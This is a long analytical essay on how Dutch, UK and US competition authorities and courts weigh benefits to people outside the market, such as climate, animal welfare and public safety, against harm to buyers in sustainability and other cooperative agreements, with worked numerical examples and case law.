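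Peter van Horne, the economist who had calculated the €1.46, objected that ACM had misused it. According to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, he said it was the extra cost to supermarkets, which might not pass all of it on. This objection is serious because, if shoppers had paid about 56% of the cost, the plan would have broken even. He also complained that ACM had assigned the whole cost to breast fillet instead of spreading it over all the meat. That matters less, because ACM would then also have had to count what people would pay for wings and thighs from better-treated chickens.

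Another weakness is that the value people put on animal welfare partly depends on what others do. Respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for a type of chicken that many other people bought. This made no difference in ACM's calculation, which treated both ordinary chicken and the Chicken of Tomorrow as types that many people buy. Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, reanalysed ACM's data and found that people choose the less humane meat more readily when many others do the same. An agreement that takes cheap chicken off the shelves might therefore make people value the better kind more than they did in the survey. But they would have had to value animal welfare nearly twice as much to close the gap.

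The survey may also have erred in the other direction. Its respondents would apparently have paid almost €12 a kilo extra for chicken with one star under the Better Life label, which the Dutch animal protection society awards. Supermarkets charged only about €3 extra, but few people bought it. ACM attributed this to shoppers knowing too little about the label. But people may overstate what they would pay when the money isn't real. If so, the Chicken of Tomorrow was worth less than 82 cents, and the case for ACM's conclusion was stronger than it looked.

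Public opinion was more favourable to the plan. NL Times reported in *Survey* (2015) that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreements. The poll was commissioned by Natuur & Milieu, an environmental group that defended them, and it is easier to approve of more expensive chicken in general than to pay an extra €1.46 a kilo for it.

ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, because supermarkets already competed by offering more humane meat. Van der Veer (2015), in *Valuing Sustainability?*, found this unconvincing because the humane varieties were niche products for people who cared less about price, and a supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken on its own might lose many customers to its rivals.

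In 2020 ACM reported, in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the blocked plan would have required. The supermarkets had made this change without a joint agreement. This is fairly strong evidence against van der Veer's worry, although ACM was reviewing the effects of its own decision and an agreement might have worked sooner.

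### The 2020 draft: society as a whole

In July 2020 ACM published a draft of its *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*, in which it departed from full compensation for one type of agreement. An environmental-damage agreement had to meet two conditions:

1. it aims to prevent or limit obvious environmental damage;
2. it efficiently helps the country comply with an international or national standard for preventing such damage, to which the government is bound.

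For these agreements, ACM would weigh the benefits to society as a whole against the harm to buyers. Every other agreement still had to compensate its buyers in full, including any on animal welfare, working conditions or an environmental standard stricter than the one binding the government. In one of ACM's examples, pig slaughterhouses agree to sell only pork from animals raised in better conditions. The agreement raises the price by 10% at first and by just under 5% after ten years, but consumers are willing to pay only 3% more, so the agreement fails.

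ACM mainly argued that it can be fair for buyers of a polluting product to bear some of the cost, because their demand "essentially creates the problem for which society needs to find solutions". Buyers also belong to the society that benefits and usually gain as much as anyone else. And when firms make emission cuts that the government has already promised, the government needs fewer other measures to keep its promise.

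The condition about a binding standard also partly answers Don's 2013 objection that producers would decide for themselves what the public interest was. Under the draft, the state had already decided, and the firms were only helping it reach its goal. The condition explains where ACM drew the line better than the argument about demand does. That argument would apply equally to cheap chicken, since its buyers create the demand for crowded barns, but ACM had no official price for chickens' welfare.

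ACM valued pollution at prevention cost, meaning what other measures to reach the same target would cost. To test whether an agreement was efficient, it would compare the cost to buyers with the value of the avoided emissions at that price. This in effect checked whether the agreement was a cheaper way to meet the target than the alternatives, so ACM did not need to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide would do in Bangladesh or in 2150. Foreigners and future people mattered only indirectly, because the government had considered the risks of global warming when it set the target.

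In ACM's main example, five producers of a semi-finished product, sold mostly in the Netherlands, agree to make their factories carbon-neutral within five years. They are outside the EU's emissions trading system, so the waterbed effect does not arise. The price rises by 7%, and the people who buy the end product make up 30% of the Dutch population. ACM gave no monetary amounts, but suppose that the higher price costs these buyers €40 million and the lower emissions are worth €100 million to Dutch society. The buyers' share of that benefit is €30 million, which is €10 million less than their added cost, so the agreement fails if buyers must be fully compensated. ACM would have counted the whole €100 million and approved it.

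When the draft came out, van de Sanden and Eijssen (2020), in *Dutch competition authority offers more leeway for environmental sustainability initiatives*, wondered whether ACM would now have allowed the coal closures and the Chicken of Tomorrow. On ACM's own figures, it would not. The coal calculation already included the value of cleaner air to the whole country. The chicken plan was mainly about animal welfare, which the exception did not cover, and ACM had already counted its environmental benefits in full. The draft would instead have helped agreements that cut emissions outside the EU cap and whose buyers are a minority of the population.

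For agreements that still failed, ACM suggested going to the legislature. A bill before the Dutch parliament would have allowed a minister to make a private sustainability plan binding on the whole industry. ACM noted that this might suit plans that mostly benefited people other than the buyers. Don had given a similar answer in 2013.

### From an interpretation to a promise

ACM published a second draft in January 2021, after a public consultation. Among other things, it revised the line between environmental-damage agreements and other agreements. ACM did not adopt a final version because the European authorities were still discussing how to assess such agreements under Article 101(3). According to its *Memo concerning the results of the public consultation*, ACM preferred a single policy for the whole EU and would use the draft as a "prioritization instrument" in the meantime. The draft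 guided ACM's choice of cases for more than two years without becoming official guidance.

The Commission set a single policy in June 2023, when it published guidelines that kept the full compensation requirement. On 4 October 2023, ACM replaced its draft with a policy rule that follows the Commission's approach. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, explained in ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* that many sustainability agreements affect trade between member states and so also fall under Article 101.

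But ACM kept two exceptions where it will not take enforcement action. One is for firms that agree to obey a binding national or European sustainability rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or enforced, for example on recycling waste. The other, for environmental-damage agreements, is what remains of the 2020 proposal. The definition of these agreements is now slightly broader. According to the law firm Stibbe's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation*, they may contribute efficiently either to a national or international standard or to a specific policy goal for preventing environmental damage.

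ACM will end its investigation of such an agreement if a first look suggests that:

1. the agreement is plausibly necessary for the environmental benefits;
2. those benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition;
3. the buyers in the relevant market receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits;
4. enough competition remains.

The rule differs from the Commission's approach in its third condition. Buyers must get something worth having, but they may still end up worse off. ACM's wording is close to that of the MasterCard judgment, in which the Court of Justice required an appreciable advantage for the shops that paid the fee. ACM has not set a minimum share. The rule does not cover agreements against other dangers, so firms that wanted to prevent accidents with AI, for example, could use this exception only if they were also preventing environmental damage.

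ACM explained that guidance sets out how an authority interprets the law, while a policy rule sets out how it will use its own powers, such as the power to impose fines. The 2020 draft was guidance, since ACM was proposing that buyers could receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits without full compensation. In its 2023 policy rule, ACM dropped that claim and said only that it would leave some agreements alone. The statute still has the same four conditions. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and competition from hot topic to business as usual* (2023) noted that the rule was less than half as long as the draft, and concluded that ACM no longer wanted to push the debate forward.

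In the five producers example, buyers get 30% of the benefits, which looks appreciable, so ACM would probably not pursue the producers. But the buyers are still €10 million worse off, so on the Commission's reading the agreement is void. ACM's decision not to enforce would not prevent a customer from suing over the higher price, or the Commission from stepping in if the agreement affected trade between member states. Stibbe warns that firms that satisfy ACM may still risk a Commission fine.

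### What ACM has let through

In 2022, while it was using the second draft to choose its cases, ACM responded favourably to several plans. In February it said that energy system operators could work together to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In June it sent Shell and TotalEnergies a no-action letter, meaning it did not intend to act against their agreement on storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea. In July it approved of soft-drink suppliers' plan to stop using plastic handles.

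Since the policy rule took effect, ACM has regularly published informal guidance on other plans. In October 2023 it welcomed a scheme by waste collectors to encourage recycling. In 2024 it dealt with a sustainability initiative by the online shops' association Thuiswinkel, the recycling of coffee capsules, banks' work on sustainability reports and a collaboration between asphalt producers. In 2025 it looked at efforts to make the natural stone supply chain more sustainable and at cooperation in the metals sector. By late July 2026 it had also allowed brick manufacturers to set up a deposit scheme for pallets, charity shops to strengthen their position in textile recycling, the maritime sector to build cleaner ships together, and clothing companies to study what returned goods cost.

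None of these is a clear case in which benefits to outsiders made up for a loss to buyers, and ACM's list does not label any of them an environmental-damage agreement. Most of the subjects suggest that buyers had little to lose. A deposit on pallets or a joint study of returns, for example, should hardly affect what customers pay, so firms could usually defend such plans without counting benefits to anyone else.

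The carbon storage plan is the most likely exception, because its whole purpose is to cut emissions. But its customers are companies that want to get rid of carbon dioxide, and their own gain may be enough to justify the plan if it gives them a service they could not otherwise buy. Many of these companies probably also need allowances under the EU cap, so the climate benefit from storing their emissions would face the same objection as in the coal case.

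Firms whose plan depended on the wider test would have reasons not to ask ACM about it. To use the exception, they would have to show who gains, and this could reveal that their own customers lose. Those customers could then sue, and ACM's promise would be no defence.

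## Why does the UK count all its consumers, but only for climate agreements?

UK law has the same fair share condition as EU law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, usually reads the condition as the European Commission does. The CMA made one exception in its Green Agreements Guidance, published on 12 October 2023. When an agreement among competitors helps combat climate change, the CMA will count the climate benefits to all UK consumers, including people who buy nothing from the firms. It counts other environmental benefits only to the extent that they reach the firms' own customers.

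The guidance covers agreements that aim to reduce environmental harm, for example by improving air quality, conserving wildlife or using fewer raw materials. The Commission's chapter on sustainability also covers social goals, as Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* points out. If British retailers agree to improve working conditions in their suppliers' factories, they have to rely on the CMA's general guidance on agreements between competitors.

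### The ordinary rule and the exception

For most environmental agreements, the CMA counts benefits only to consumers in the affected market or in one that substantially overlaps with it, according to Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023). The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) gives the example of an agreement that cuts plastic use. Society as a whole may gain, but the firms can count only their buyers' share of the gain. As in the EU, that share can include what buyers would pay to avoid harming others, if the firms have evidence of it. The law firm Freshfields found the final guidance broadly consistent with the draft.

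The CMA's example of a climate change agreement is a group of delivery companies that switch to electric vans. Suppose the switch adds £55 million a year to their customers' bills, the lower emissions are worth £60 million a year, and the customers make up 60% of UK consumers. Under the ordinary rule, the agreement fails because the customers' share of the benefit is £36 million, less than the increase in their bills. Under the climate exception, the companies can count the whole £60 million, so they meet the fair share condition, but they still have to meet the other three conditions. Rosenboom (2024) compares the two authorities and calls the UK approach exceptionally broad.

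Electric vans also make the air in towns cleaner, which is an environmental benefit but not a climate one. The CMA calls an agreement with both kinds of benefit a mixed agreement. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the companies assess the two kinds separately, then add them and compare the total with the harm. Suppose the cleaner air is worth £20 million a year to UK residents and the vans cost customers £70 million instead of £55 million. The companies can count all £60 million of the climate benefit but only the customers' 60% share of the cleaner air benefit, which is £12 million. The total is £72 million, so the agreement just passes.

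The CMA's consultation draft required a climate change agreement to contribute to the UK's binding climate targets. In the final version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), an agreement need only contribute to combating climate change. This helps firms with foreign suppliers, because cutting emissions on a Brazilian farm does little for a target that covers emissions in the UK. The targets still matter later in the assessment, because firms that want to use the exception must show that the benefits at least match what the law or a well-established national or international target requires.

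The CMA's other examples in the draft were manufacturers that jointly phase out a process emitting carbon dioxide, and financial firms that agree not to lend to or insure fossil fuel producers. Even so, Clifford Chance (2023) asked for a clearer line between climate and other environmental agreements, and Stephenson Harwood's *A "green" light or a cautious approach* (2023) still found the line blurred in the final version. This matters less than it may seem, because the rule on mixed agreements requires firms to classify each benefit rather than the agreement as a whole. Planting trees, for example, can count in full for the carbon the trees absorb and in part for the birds that live in them.

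### How does a global benefit become a UK benefit?

Most of the people who gain from a cooler climate live outside the UK, but Oxera's *Green agreements* confirms that only UK consumers count in the final guidance. Even so, the CMA doesn't ask firms to estimate how much of the avoided damage would have happened in the UK. It presumes that cutting emissions abroad benefits UK consumers, since greenhouse gases have the same effect wherever they come from.

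In the draft, the CMA suggested that firms value the benefit by multiplying the tonnes saved by an established carbon price, such as the price of allowances in the UK's emissions trading scheme. It told the delivery companies that they could set the whole reduction in carbon dioxide against the harm, without dividing it between their customers and other UK consumers. It did not describe any step for dividing the benefit between the UK and the rest of the world.

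The CMA (2024) applied this when the conservation organisation WWF-UK asked about a plan for supermarkets. Retailers with about 60% of the UK grocery market would jointly require some of their suppliers to set net zero emissions targets. Each retailer would have to include suppliers responsible for at least 80% of its supply-chain emissions, up from 50% under an earlier commitment. The retailers would reward suppliers that set targets, for example with better payment terms, and penalise those that didn't, perhaps by no longer stocking their products.

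WWF-UK estimated that the higher coverage could save up to 12 million extra tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2030 if every grocery retailer joined. The CMA cut this to about 7 million tonnes because only 60% of the market would take part. It then applied the Treasury's carbon values, which are in 2022 prices.

| Year | Extra tonnes saved | Central value per tonne | Total, central value | Total, low to high |
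|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 7 million | £294 | £2.2 billion | £1.1–3.3 billion |
| 2050 | about 15 million | £398 | £6.1 billion | £3.0–9.1 billion |

The CMA did not reduce these totals to a UK share. About one person in 120 lives in the UK, so if £2.2 billion were the worldwide damage avoided and everyone benefited equally, UK residents would gain about £18 million.

The Treasury's values, however, are prevention costs, like the prices in the Dutch authority's 2020 draft. They measure the cost of meeting the UK's climate targets. When a food company in the UK cuts its emissions by a tonne, people in the UK therefore get the whole saving. That reasoning works less well for a tonne cut on a foreign farm, which doesn't help the UK meet its targets. In that case, the CMA is in effect crediting UK consumers with a benefit that mostly goes to other people.

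A price per tonne also means firms don't have to decide whether future people count. In the draft, the CMA accepted that environmental benefits may take a long time to arrive. It told firms to use an appropriate discount rate, but warned that traditional discounting might undervalue environmental benefits in the distant future. It did not specify whether "UK consumers" include people who are not yet born. The CMA valued each tonne avoided in 2050 at £398 without asking who would gain or when, though much of the benefit will go to people born after it gave its opinion in 2024. For a benefit with no official price, such as a cleaner river, firms have to work out how much of it their own customers will enjoy.

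### What difference has the exception made?

Firms, charities and trade associations can ask the CMA for an informal opinion on a plan under its open-door policy. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the parties deal with the ones it raises, it will not fine them later, provided they didn't hide anything important. The CMA relies on what the parties tell it and does not rule on whether the agreement is lawful.

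The WWF-UK opinion was the first in which the CMA considered an exemption under the climate exception, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The CMA relied more on the low risk of harm than on the benefits to all UK consumers. It thought the plan might raise suppliers' costs or drive some of them out of business, but that the risk of significant harm was low because each retailer would choose its own suppliers, set its own prices and still compete for shoppers. It couldn't rule out harm to shoppers in some products, so it also considered the benefits. It found reasonable grounds to expect that these would at least equal the harm, which it didn't try to quantify. It warned that the real benefits would probably be smaller than its estimates, because some suppliers would have cut their emissions anyway and others would miss their targets.

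The exception probably didn't change the result. Nearly everyone in the UK buys groceries, so the shoppers who might pay more are almost the same people as "all UK consumers". The benefit looked so large because each tonne was counted at its full value, which would have produced billions of pounds under the ordinary rule too. The exception matters more for products that only a minority buys, such as flights or new cars. The supermarket plan may not have gone ahead in this form anyway. According to the CMA's *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal* (2024), WWF-UK told the CMA that parts of the plan might change or be replaced by other initiatives.

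The other opinions depended even less on benefits to outsiders. In November 2023, the CMA (2023) gave its opinion on a plan from the Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the Fairtrade mark in the UK. Supermarkets would commit to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa for three to five years, so that growers could afford to invest in less damaging farming methods. The extra purchases would be less than 15% of UK banana imports, 10% of cocoa imports and 5% of coffee imports, and each supermarket would set its own prices. The CMA concluded that the plan was unlikely to have an appreciable effect on competition, so it needed no exemption and the CMA did not weigh the environmental benefits against any harm. The CMA refused to consider the other benefits to growers because they were outside the open-door policy.

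The CMA gave its third opinion, in March 2025, to the Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association. As Ashurst's *CMA's informal opinion on ESG supply chain initiative* explains, the federation wanted to recommend that its members use a single platform for data on their suppliers' environmental and social records. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation* notes that the federation seems to be the first applicant to have revised its plan after talking to the CMA. A shared source of data does not itself cut emissions, so this case was unlikely to be a good test of the climate exception.

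The fourth opinion, which the CMA posted in January 2026, could have been a better test. The consultancy 3Keel runs a scheme in which food producers, water companies and insurers jointly pay farmers to look after soil, water and wildlife. 3Keel argued that the scheme had nothing to do with how these companies compete. The CMA disagreed because companies increasingly compete on their environmental record. It also worried that the guide prices 3Keel gave to farmers might lead them all to ask for similar amounts.

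An exemption might have dealt with this worry, but the CMA could not assess one because 3Keel had not argued for it. According to Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs*, this left open how much weight the CMA would give to climate benefits for all UK consumers. The CMA said it did not expect to act against the scheme's overall framework, subject to conditions. It left the parties to assess each joint purchase or sale themselves.

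As of March 2026, the CMA had not revised the guidance, and its open-door policy was still in place. In the opinions it had published by then, it had never relied on larger gains to other people in the UK to approve an agreement that clearly left buyers worse off.

### Why only climate?

The CMA justified the exception in its 2023 consultation by arguing that the size of the risk, the degree of public concern and successive governments' binding commitments together made climate change "a special category of threat". It also said in the draft that the effects on the planet might be immeasurable once the climate passed certain tipping points.

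The CMA also argued that counting only the buyers' benefits would have perverse results, because a company may not switch to cleaner but more expensive energy unless its rivals do too. This is a good reason to allow some agreements, but it isn't specific to climate. A manufacturer that wants to use a less polluting material has the same problem, and the CMA used that example in its chapter on ordinary environmental agreements.

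Many respondents to the consultation thought the CMA had drawn the line in the wrong place. Holmes (2023), writing with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, urged it to include "other systemic existential threats" such as biodiversity loss and ecosystem degradation. Cleary Gottlieb wanted the exception to cover any agreement to reduce major environmental harm with worldwide effect. Its examples included sustainable fishing methods and bans on insecticides that do lasting damage to pollinators. It also wanted the CMA to weigh costs and benefits worldwide, not just in the UK.

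Frontier Economics (2023), a consultancy, recommended the same treatment for other environmental agreements. One would expect this from economists, who judge an externality by its size rather than its cause. Allen & Overy accepted the CMA's reasons for favouring climate agreements but suggested that similar principles could apply to a broader set of goals. Linklaters' *UK CMA's sustainability consultation* asked only that the CMA keep biodiversity under review.

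The CMA had anticipated the objection in its consultation paper. It called biodiversity agreements critically important but not in the same category as climate agreements, and offered to discuss them with firms under its open-door policy. It kept this position in the final guidance. In the draft, it had said it was generally cautious because counting benefits to outsiders could lead authorities to trade off competition against all sorts of other policy goals and leave some consumers worse off.

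That is a reason to have a limit somewhere, but the CMA's three criteria don't clearly put it at climate change. The government also has a legal target for biodiversity, which is to halt the decline in species abundance in England by 2030. The size of a risk and public concern are both matters of degree, and the CMA did not say how much of either is enough. A practical defence would be more convincing. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and the government publishes a value for it. There is no comparable figure for a species of bee, so the CMA would have to decide for itself how much shoppers should pay to save one. But this defence would not justify excluding air pollution, which authorities can also value, as the Dutch authority did in the coal case.

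The CMA's legal argument isn't specific to climate change either. In *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), a dispute over the same kind of card fee as in the EU case, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that benefits to one set of consumers should not make up for harm to a different set. The CMA replied in the draft that climate benefits go to society as a whole, which includes the buyers who pay more. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, made the same point in a speech quoted by Macfarlanes. But society as a whole, including those buyers, also benefits from cleaner air or surviving bees. And buyers can lose more than they get back even when society gains overall, which the Supreme Court's principle seems meant to prevent.

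The CMA seems to have recognised the risk, because it wrote that its approach was in line with the case law but that, in any event, it would not prioritise enforcement against climate change agreements that followed the guidance. Like the Dutch authority's promise, this commitment would not stop customers who paid more from suing. If the CMA extended the exception to another danger, such as the loss of species or an AI accident, firms that relied on it would face the same uncertainty in court.

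## Whose benefits count in US antitrust law?

The Sherman Act has no fair share condition and does not mention consumers, so the courts have had to decide whose losses make a restraint unreasonable. They now look mainly at the people who buy from the firms, sell to them or work for them. Benefits to anyone else have rarely helped a defendant, even when judges accepted that they were real.

### The consumer welfare standard

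For most of the Act's first ninety years, the courts enforced it for several reasons at once. In 1897 the Supreme Court worried that large combinations could ruin "small dealers and worthy men" even if they lowered prices. In 1962, ruling against a merger of two shoe companies, it held that Congress had wanted to protect small, locally owned businesses and had accepted that prices might sometimes be higher as a result.

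Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in a 1966 article and in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* that Congress had only one aim when it passed the Sherman Act in 1890, consumer welfare, and that judges who pursued other aims were making policy without authority. In 1979 the Supreme Court cited the book when it called the Act a "consumer welfare prescription". Other scholars dispute Bork's history. Robert Lande, for example, argued in 1982 that Congress mainly wanted to stop monopolists from taking money from their customers. But the courts adopted the consumer welfare standard, under which they judge conduct by its effect on price, output, quality and innovation.

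People who use the term disagree about who counts as a consumer. Bork included the firms' profits, because shareholders are consumers too, so his "consumer welfare" was really the surplus of buyers and sellers added together. Many lawyers and officials mean the buyers' surplus alone. Others count all the firms' trading partners, which also protects workers and suppliers when firms agree to pay them less. Three made-up agreements among competitors show how the versions differ:

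| Agreement | Buyers and sellers together | Buyers only | All trading partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers lose $10 million and the firms gain $30 million | Allow | Block | Block |
| Suppliers lose $20 million, the firms gain $15 million and prices stay the same | Block | Allow | Block |
| Buyers lose $15 million and people outside the market gain cleaner air worth $60 million | Block | Block | Block |

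All three versions block the clean air agreement, because none of them counts externalities. Some critics, such as the law professors Tim Wu and Lina Khan, want the courts to protect the process of competition instead of adding up gains. The agreement would still be blocked under that approach, because rivals who promise not to compete with each other interfere with that process.

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, had joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a passage in which the agencies accepted that a collaboration might make goods cheaper, more valuable to consumers or available sooner, all of which are gains to buyers.

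Defendants who want credit for helping someone else face two legal questions that people often merge:

- Can a benefit that has nothing to do with competition, such as public safety or a cooler climate, justify a restraint?
- Can a competitive benefit, such as a lower price, count if it goes to buyers in a different market from the one where the restraint does harm?

US courts have been much stricter about counting benefits unrelated to competition, such as cleaner air for people who buy nothing or benefits to future people, than about counting benefits in other markets. If more efficient washing machines cut a water company's costs, for example, its customers' lower bills are a benefit in another market.

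### Can public safety justify a restraint?

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, offices and factories for clients. Its code of ethics prohibited members from giving clients information that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer, so clients chose by reputation and discussed the fee afterwards. When the government sued in 1972, the Society replied that price competition would push engineers into hasty and inferior work, which would endanger the public.

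Much of that danger would fall on people who never hire an engineer, such as drivers crossing a bridge. The Society was in effect asking the courts to count an out-of-market benefit, although the case predates the term. The trial judge made no findings on whether cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to.

In the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), Justice Stevens explained that the rule of reason considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every argument that sounds reasonable. In 1711, for example, an English court upheld a man's promise not to compete nearby with the buyer of his bakery. Nobody would have paid as much for the bakery without the promise, and people are more willing to build up a business that they can sell. Rather than claim that their ban on competitive bidding made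 competition work better, the engineers argued that competition itself was harmful, a view Congress had already rejected. Stevens wrote that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

He also argued that competition generally improves safety and durability as well as price. That is plausible for a client who wants a sound building and can choose an engineer who will design one, but much less so for the drivers on the bridge, whose safety the client may undervalue. States can deal with that problem through building codes and licences, and the Court was unwilling to let engineers solve it by agreeing not to compete.

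The Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* allows professional bodies to adopt rules that make competition fairer, and the Court mentioned a rule against deceptively low bids as something the Society could ask the trial judge to allow. Only five of the eight participating justices joined the discussion of the rule of reason. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wrote separately that the case did not require a decision on whether professions could ever rely on benefits other than more competition. The Society's own account of the case calls the ban a per se violation, but Justice Stevens rejected its defence under the rule of reason, so firms that escape the per se rule still cannot rely on the same argument.

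The Court applied this to dentists in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. A group of dentists agreed not to send them, arguing that insurers who relied on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court held that the agreement could not be upheld under the rule of reason without some "countervailing procompetitive virtue", and that concern for the quality of care did not qualify.

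The Justice Department had told the Court that it need not decide how to treat claims about quality of care, because the dentists had produced no facts to support theirs. The Court agreed that the evidence was missing, but it also rejected the argument in principle, because the dentists were assuming that patients and insurers would make bad choices if they had more information. Stevens had ruled out that defence in the engineers' case. The argument failed even though the supposed beneficiaries were the dentists' own patients.

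The case closest to an agreement that benefits outsiders involved criminal defence lawyers. In the early 1980s the District of Columbia paid private lawyers to represent defendants who could not afford one, and about 100 lawyers did most of this work. Their pay was capped at $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of these lawyers refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. Within ten days, the officials who ran the criminal courts believed the system was about to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work. The FTC estimated that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4–5 million a year, roughly what it had paid these lawyers in 1982.

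*Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned lawyers who boycotted a city to raise the rates it paid them to represent defendants. The city was the only buyer, and the people who stood to gain from better-paid lawyers were the defendants, who paid nothing. An administrative law judge at the FTC wanted to dismiss the complaint because city officials seemed to think the result was good, so there was "no harm done", but the FTC disagreed. In the Supreme Court, Justice Stevens was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the increase had produced better representation, and that the city would not have raised the rates without the boycott, at least until Congress changed the federal law that capped them. He still ruled against the lawyers because it was not the Court's task to judge "the social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing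 agreements".

So the Court assumed a real benefit to people outside the market and gave it no weight. The lawyers' position was also weaker because they were raising their own pay. They compared themselves to Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants in the 1960s to demand equal treatment, a boycott the Court had held was protected by the First Amendment. Stevens replied that those residents had sought no special advantage for themselves. This distinction might help people with no commercial interest in a boycott. Competitors would be taking a risk if they relied on it, even for an agreement that costs them money, because the Court had described the residents as customers, not as rivals limiting their own output.

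### Social aims as consumer benefits

Defendants have done better when they could describe a social aim as something their customers wanted. In 1983 a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed the American Medical Association to defend its rule that doctors should not work with chiropractors as a matter of patient care. The association had to show that its concern for patients was genuine, objectively reasonable and its main motive, and that it had no less restrictive way to act on that concern. At a new trial, it did not prove all of these points. The defence also covered only doctors' concern for their own patients, who are buyers.

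The most generous decision is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. From 1958 the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it. They also met each year to agree on how much the family of each student admitted to more than one of them should pay. As a result, they did not compete for gifted students from wealthy families by offering scholarships. The Justice Department treated this as price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled in 1991, but MIT went to trial and lost.

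MIT told the appeals court that the agreement left more money for poorer students, who could then afford a university they would otherwise have had to refuse. It said this gave those students more choice and improved the product for everyone, because students learn from classmates with different backgrounds. The judges found these arguments strong enough to require a full analysis under the rule of reason and sent the case back to the trial court. They added that a better educational system benefits society and that universities should extend it to people from as many backgrounds as possible.

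The universities' agreement took money from some students and gave it to others, but all of them were customers in the same market. That makes it closer to the Spanish credit register, under which some borrowers lost and others gained, than to an agreement whose benefits go to non-buyers. The judges' remarks about society explained why the benefits should be considered, but they did not rule that a benefit to society would be enough on its own to justify an agreement. No court decided whether MIT was right, because the government settled with it before a second trial. In 1994 Congress passed an exemption that let universities with need-blind admissions agree on common principles for awarding aid. It expired in 2022.

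Apple won a similar argument 30 years later. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's rules that let iPhone users install apps only from Apple's own store and required developers to use its payment system for digital purchases. In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted security and privacy as procompetitive reasons for the rules. Many people buy an iPhone partly because they think it is safer than an Android phone, so Apple was competing by offering them safety. The engineers could not make this argument for their ban, because the people an unsafe bridge would endanger were not the clients who paid for it, and the engineers were not competing with anyone by agreeing to hide their prices.

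Some lawyers think the Supreme Court has not completely settled whether unrelated benefits count. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent wrote that the engineers' case "arguably" prevents courts from weighing non-competition benefits against competitive harm. The hedge is reasonable given Blackmun's separate opinion and the Third Circuit's remarks. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes' pay, a unanimous Supreme Court noted that it had regularly refused to make exceptions for restraints that served important social objectives, so anyone who wants such an exception has to ask Congress.

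### Can a gain in one market make up for harm in another?

A different line of cases concerns competitive benefits that go to buyers other than those harmed. The usual starting point is *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. The merged bank would have had at least 30% of commercial banking in the city and its suburbs. The banks argued that it would be big enough to compete with New York banks for very large loans and would help attract business to Philadelphia.

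The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if a benefit in one market could excuse harm in another, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. The Court also refused to uphold a harmful merger because of "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". That refusal would also exclude gains to Philadelphia's other businesses and residents. But the case was about mergers, which fall under the Clayton Act, so judges in Sherman Act cases have had to decide how far to follow it.

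*United States v. Topco Associates* (1972) extended the idea to agreements among competitors. Topco was a buying association for about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains, which sold groceries under its brands. Each chain had a territory where the others could not sell Topco goods. The trial court accepted that this helped the chains compete with larger rivals such as A&P. The Supreme Court reversed and held that dividing territories was illegal per se. Justice Marshall wrote that judges could not meaningfully weigh a loss of competition in one part of the economy against a gain in another, and that only Congress should make such choices.

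Marshall's reason was broader than the case needed. Shoppers who paid more for Topco peas because only one local chain sold them were probably the same people who gained from a stronger rival to A&P. The Supreme Court has since become more willing to consider justifications for restraints that are part of a useful joint venture, and many lawyers doubt that it would treat Topco's territories as illegal per se today. But it has never overruled the decision, and opponents of cross-market balancing still cite Marshall's remarks.

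In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court avoided the problem by defining a single market that included both shops and cardholders. American Express charged shops higher fees than Visa or Mastercard and spent more on rewards for cardholders. Its contracts prohibited shops from encouraging customers to pay with a cheaper card. The federal government and a group of states showed that the fees to shops had risen, but the Court ruled five to four that this was not enough. It reasoned that a card company sells one thing, a transaction, to a shop and a cardholder at the same moment, so the plaintiffs had to show that the restrictions harmed the two groups taken together.

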